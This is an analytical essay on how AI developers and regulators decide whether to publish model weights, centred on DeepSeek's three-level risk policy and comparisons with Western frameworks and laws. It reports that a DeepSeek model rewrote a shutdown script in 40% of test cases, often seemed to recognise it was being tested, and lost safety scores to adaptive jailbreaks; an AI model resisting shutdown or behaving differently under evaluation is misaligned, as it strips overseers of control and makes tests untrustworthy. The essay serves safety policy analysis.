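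How much testers lose by cutting a model off from the internet depends on the subject. To answer written questions about biology, a model mostly needs to read, so testers can give it a large saved copy of useful web pages and lose little. A hacking agent also has to act on other computers and see how they respond, which a simulated network reproduces only in part.

One compromise is to run the dangerous tasks offline with the safeguards off, then run harmless tasks online with the safeguards on. If internet access raises the model's score on the harmless tasks from 50% to 60%, say, the developer can allow for a similar gain on the dangerous ones. That estimate would be a guess, since a browser helped gpt-oss much more with biology than with hacking.

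For a hosted model, this gap is tolerable because few customers will ever have the model both online and without safeguards. Anyone who downloads published weights can run it that way on the first day. That setup is also the riskiest to test, so the developer has to add the uncertainty to its safety margin and require a lower offline score before publishing the weights.

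## Rules that turn test results into a release decision

If a developer requires a lower danger score to publish a model's weights than to host the model, it has to state how much lower, preferably before it sees the results. Companies put such rules in safety frameworks, and governments have begun to add their own. Useful points of comparison are which version of the model testers must examine, what result blocks a release, who decides, whether a public download has to meet a higher standard than hosted access, and how large a margin the developer has to keep, which the rules tend to leave vaguest.

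### DeepSeek's three levels

For years the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its models' weights and told the public little about their dangers. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had tested for such risks internally and that Chinese companies did not announce their findings. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of a risk management policy on its website.

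DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. In each area separately, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, because a model that trails on average could still lead in one dangerous skill (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three levels based on the comparison. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes these levels in the most detail.

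| Level in a risk area | What the model can do | Condition for a public download |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as much as the strongest open-weight model, but less than the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, the ethics committee's approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At least as much as the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally. The ethics committee must also approve. |

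A red line is the point at which DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, and a red-line analysis estimates how close the model is to it. Exame defines the safety margin as the distance between that point and the risk that remains after protective measures. On a hosted service, those measures include filters and monitoring. If the weights can be downloaded, the developer can count only the measures that stay with them. At L2, the policy gives priority to safeguards that still work after release.

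DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model for download and whether to host it, so it can approve a model for its website and still keep the weights private. Its testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release reduce the risk enough. They then record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty and its sources, the risk this release adds, and its contribution to the total risk from all releases. Recording the total is a useful precaution because small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can suspend the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

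### Tests without the service's filters

DeepSeek's policy requires testers to switch off the filters that run on the company's servers before judging a model for download, because a downloaded copy has none of them. 程 lists this test among the conditions for L2, but 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it applies to every model the company proposes to publish. The broader rule makes more sense, because filters could make a dangerous model look weak enough for L1.

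A week before the policy came out, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for, showed how much the filters can matter. In tests of whether the model would let someone shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without the filters and 12% with them. When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters improved its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

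But a model without filters still has its trained refusals, and those alone gave OpenAI's gpt-oss a score of zero on bioweapons questions. Published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe removing the filters and don't mention malicious fine-tuning. DeepSeek may do such fine-tuning anyway, but a release rule for models with published weights should require it.

Concordia AI's findings also show that DeepSeek's levels don't account for a model's tendencies. Concordia AI judged the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area it tested. By DeepSeek's definitions, that would make the model L1 throughout, and the 40% result on shutdown would not raise its level. Rating a model on capability alone is reasonable for misuse but less so for loss of control, because most people who download a model will run it with the tendencies it came with.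 The policy tells testers to examine those tendencies, so a bad result could still count in the final judgement. Concordia AI adds that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of its normal behaviour.

### Levels that move when rivals advance

Suppose testers measure danger on a scale where 100 is the red line. DeepSeek has a model at 40, the strongest open-weight model is at 20, and the best closed model is at 80. DeepSeek's model is L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open-weight model at 45, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs neither, although nobody has changed it or learned anything new about it.

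The upper boundary also moves as closed models improve. A model that scores 80 is L3 when it is finished, but if closed models reach 90 a few months later, it becomes L2 and DeepSeek no longer has to document a margin before publishing it. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the policy by waiting.

In the worst case, a rival publishes a model at 110. DeepSeek could then rate its own model at 105 as L1, even though it is past the red line. As a general safeguard, DeepSeek promises in the policy not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but L1 does not require the analysis that would show whether the model is past the red line. DeepSeek could fix this with little extra work by doing a red-line analysis for every model it releases for download, whatever its level.

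Moving levels have some advantages. They take account of marginal risk, and comparing models is easier than deciding how much danger is too much. An L1 release also can't raise the lower boundary, because it is weaker than a model already available. The boundary rises only when somebody publishes a stronger model. But this lets the least cautious of DeepSeek's capable rivals set the standard for L1 releases, which get the least scrutiny.

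Errors in measuring the closed models would probably make DeepSeek more cautious. If its staff test those models through their ordinary interfaces, the providers' filters will block some answers and make the models look weaker than they are. DeepSeek would then rank its own model too high against them and impose unnecessary conditions.

### A company that checks itself

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. 刘 reports that they come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee invites outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of the teams that manage releases. This separation should make it harder for a product manager to rewrite a test result, but everyone involved still works for a company that may want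 the release.

DeepSeek has not published numerical limits for its red lines. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, it bases them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That is understandable, because no one is good at converting test scores into estimates of harm. But DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its margin analyses, so an outsider could not tell whether a "documented margin" is a factor of ten or a few per cent. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

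Every new model will come with a statement of which risks DeepSeek evaluated, a summary of the results and the reasons for the release decision. This improves on what Chinese developers have normally published. The Bulgarian article cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. However, readers will see the statement only after the weights are released, so they can criticise the decision but not prevent it.

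Outside tests help, but so far they have been limited. Concordia AI designed and interpreted its own tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto. But it reached the model only through an interface, so it could not alter the weights, and it published its results in late November on a version whose name suggests it dates from August. The Straits Times reports that Fangcun AI, which tested another DeepSeek model in October, took no money or free computing from the company. Fangcun also had no more access than an ordinary customer. A regulator would want testers who are as financially independent as Fangcun, have the same access as DeepSeek's own staff and do their work before the release.

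### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The release rules of the three leading Western developers start from absolute levels of danger rather than a rival's position. The table compares DeepSeek's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
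|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Without service filters, for downloads | Often a copy without refusals; for gpt-oss, also copies trained to be dangerous | Not fixed in advance; Anthropic explains its evidence in Risk Reports | The company's testers try to draw out the model's full ability |
| What blocks release | Unacceptable remaining risk or, at L3, no documented margin | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards | No single test score; Anthropic weighs the evidence as a whole | A critical capability level without adequate protection |
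| Margin | Required at L3, with no fixed size | No fixed size | No fixed size | Warning levels that a model should reach before the critical one |
| Who decides | Internal ethics committee at L2 and L3 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Company leaders | Internal governance bodies |
| Download or theft | Separate decision for downloads | Same capability levels for downloads; security against theft from "High" upwards | No published Claude weights, so theft is the main concern | Stronger security against theft at higher capability levels |

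OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for blocking a release, but the rule works better for a hosted model than for a downloadable one. It allows a model rated "High" to be released to customers if the safeguards are good enough. Hardly any safeguard lasts once people can download the model, so a "High" rating should block a downloadable release. OpenAI did not have to block gpt-oss on these grounds because it judged even the altered copies to be below "High".

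Anthropic's approach lets the company consider evidence that no fixed test was designed to catch, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know in advance what result would stop a launch. That flexibility would be much more dangerous in a company that published its models' weights.

Google DeepMind comes closest to building a margin into the tests. Its warning levels are supposed to alert staff before a model reaches the dangerous capability. How well this works depends on how often the company tests and how fast the model improves between tests. The margin would have to be much larger for models whose weights are published.

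These companies' closest equivalent to a rule about permanence is their security against theft. A stolen copy of a model's weights is much like a downloaded one, so it would be consistent for a company to choose the security for every hosted model by asking whether it could tolerate the weights becoming public.

### What a safety case can rest on

In a safety case, the developer states a claim, such as "this release will not substantially help anyone build a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A reviewer then looks for false claims or dangers missing from the argument. OpenAI now requires safety cases for some of its training.

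The argument for release can rest on inability (the model cannot give the help), on control (filters and monitoring would stop anyone getting it) or on behaviour (the model would refuse). A developer hosting the model can use all three, but one offering it for download has to rely almost entirely on inability, and must argue that this will last after other people have improved the model. Evidence that is mostly about filters can therefore be enough for hosting but nearly useless for a download.

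Suppose the argument for releasing a model needs five claims to be true, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the model runs on a hosted service, monitoring might reveal a false claim before much harm occurs. If the model is released for download, a 23% chance that at least one claim is false looks far too high, although a false claim would not necessarily lead to a disaster. The reviewer should ask for an argument with fewer assumptions or much better evidence for each one.

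The main weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them. The developer chooses the evidence, knows the model better than the reviewer and wants a particular answer. A fixed threshold is cruder but gives the developer less to argue about. Using both seems sensible when a model's weights will be published. The developer would have to show that the model is below the threshold and explain why its tests could have detected a model above it.

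### Public rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | The Act's duties apply and the Commission can enforce them; signing the code is voluntary | Developers assess the risk themselves; the Commission can act against a model afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; no state approval |
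| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar transparency duties, with reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary and confidential | Government testers can get access up to 30 days before release |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 as guidance | Warns of dangers but does not license individual models |

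The EU has the most detailed release rules. The European Commission (2025) says developers of the most advanced models can use the safety chapter of the code of practice to comply with the AI Act. Under that chapter, a developer should go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with an appropriate margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to draw out, and attackers who get around the safeguards. These are the right things to allow for, but the code lets the developer decide how large the margin should be.

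The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Under the code, developers should use safeguards that suit the way they distribute their model and that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code does not set a separate, lower danger threshold for downloadable models.

The EU code's rule on theft is much like DeepSeek's L1. METR (2025), a framework text written in the code's terms, requires strong protection for unreleased weights unless the model is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, since there is little point in guarding a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption widens whenever anyone publishes a stronger open-weight model, so the EU's rule also depends on what other developers release.

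The Commission's most direct remedy is to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works well for a hosted service. It doesn't work after the public has downloaded the weights, which is when a mistake matters most, because thousands of people will still have copies even if the developer fully complies. The EU can also fine the developer, which may deter the next release.

The American state laws mainly require companies to disclose information. California also requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and a company that publishes a false account of its risks can face a penalty. Neither state has an official who reviews the test results and can block a release. Federal testers see models earlier, but 30 days is short for gathering some of the evidence they would need. Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners, for example, ran from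 June to August. A month is enough to run a set of hacking tests or find a serious jailbreak, but the arrangement is voluntary, so the developer could ignore the findings.

The Bulgarian article reports that Chinese regulation has mostly covered public online services inside the country, while companies treated the weights they posted on international sites as research tools. Officials therefore paid more attention to hosted services, which a company can switch off, than to downloadable weights, which it can't. Framework 3.0 recognises that the most powerful models might evade safeguards and resist shutdown. The article calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in official thinking. The timing is consistent with that, but commercial pressure from customers abroad could also explain the policy, and the article gives no direct evidence of the cause.

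### One model, two decisions

The decision about the model that scored 40 on the invented danger scale is a complete example. That was the model's highest score after its developer removed its refusals and trained it as a capable attacker would. The strongest open-weight model scored 20 on the same test, and the red line is 100.

The developer thinks its testers may have understated the model's ability by a factor of 1.5. It also expects other people's tools and training methods to triple the model's ability over two years, a factor of about 1.3 every six months. It chose the two-year horizon before testing. If it hosts the model, it will repeat the tests within six months.

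| | Hosted access | Public download |
|---|---|---|
| Measured danger | 40 | 40 |
| Allowance for test error | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Allowance for later improvement | × 1.3 (six months) | × 3 (two years) |
| Danger to plan for | 78 | 180 |
| Decision | Approve, with filters, monitoring and a new test within six months | Refuse |

The developer approves hosted access because, even if someone gets past every safeguard, the model should stay below the red line until the next test. It refuses to offer the model for download because other people could then take it well past the line, and by that point the developer could do nothing about it. The two columns have the same test results and differ only in how long the developer is bound by its decision.

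The model would fail even with perfect tests, because the download figure would still be 120. Shortening the horizon to one year would reduce the expected improvement to a factor of about 1.7 and the figure to 104, which is still too high. The model would pass only if the developer stopped counting after about 11 months, and a developer eager to publish might well find a reason to do so.

The hosted approval has an expiry date for the same reason. If nobody repeats the tests, the allowance for improvement will use up the remaining distance after about 11 months. After that, the developer can keep hosting the model only if it shows that its filters and monitoring are good enough, because it can no longer rely on the model being too weak. It also has to keep the weights secure throughout, because a stolen copy would improve as much as a downloaded one.

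Withholding this model would prevent some harm, because the existing open-weight model would reach only 90 with the same allowances. If a rival now publishes a model at 45, it is less clear that withholding this one would prevent harm. The invented model would then fall to L1 under DeepSeek's levels and could probably be downloaded soon afterwards, but it would still fail under a fixed red line.

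The developer could still give users some form of access. It could publish a smaller version that measures 20, or 90 with both allowances. It could let researchers fine-tune the larger model on its servers. Or it could try to remove the dangerous skill, as DeepSeek's policy allows, and then repeat the attacker's training to see whether the skill comes back.

### Should someone outside the company decide?

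In the example, the developer chose the red line, the allowance for error, the horizon and the testers. It could have approved the download by making two or three of those choices slightly more generous, without falsifying anything. This is probably the best argument for letting an outside body decide on downloads, because a company gets much of the benefit of a popular release and would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

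An outside body could also do what no single company can, which is to compare confidential results from several developers, add up the risk from all their releases, and hold every company to the same red line. DeepSeek might then be able to stop moving its levels, because a rival in the same country could not publish a more dangerous model first. Rivals in other countries still could, so a national regulator would solve only part of this problem.

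Delay is the most obvious drawback. Developers of useful models would have to wait, and so would hospitals and small companies that want to run them privately. Hugging Face needed a downloadable model to investigate the attack on its systems when hosted models refused to help. If a regulator took six months over each decision, some models would be nearly obsolete by the time it approved them. The regulator would also tend to be too cautious, since people would blame it for an attack but would seldom notice the benefits they lost when it rejected a model.

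Secrecy is harder to avoid because the most important evidence may include instructions for an attack, so a regulator can't publish all of it. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator much as they now have to trust DeepSeek's committee. But the regulator could at least publish which version it tested, the size of the margin and the reasons for its decision without helping anyone make a weapon. A confidential framework for voluntary tests doesn't provide even this much reassurance, however good the tests are.

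A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Few people can run these tests, and many of them have worked for a leading developer or might like to. Companies that sell hosted access would also benefit from strict rules on downloadable models, because free ones compete with theirs. These companies may sincerely believe that open weights are dangerous, but a regulator should be wary of letting them choose the red line. Governments also have their own interests. An intelligence agency that learns of a powerful hacking model during a confidential test might prefer to use it secretly rather than warn the companies whose software it can break.

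These objections make outside approval of every model a bad idea, but they are weaker against a rule that requires approval only before a developer releases the weights of a model near the red line for download. The developer could host the model in the meantime, so most users would lose less from the delay. The rule could give the regulator a deadline of, say, 90 days. If the regulator missed it, hosted access would continue and the weights would stay private until the regulator decided. Keeping the weights private protects against an irreversible mistake, but it also lets a slow regulator block a release without giving a reason, so the developer would need the right to demand a decision from a court. University groups and small companies that can't afford to host a large model would still lose more from the delay than OpenAI or DeepSeek.
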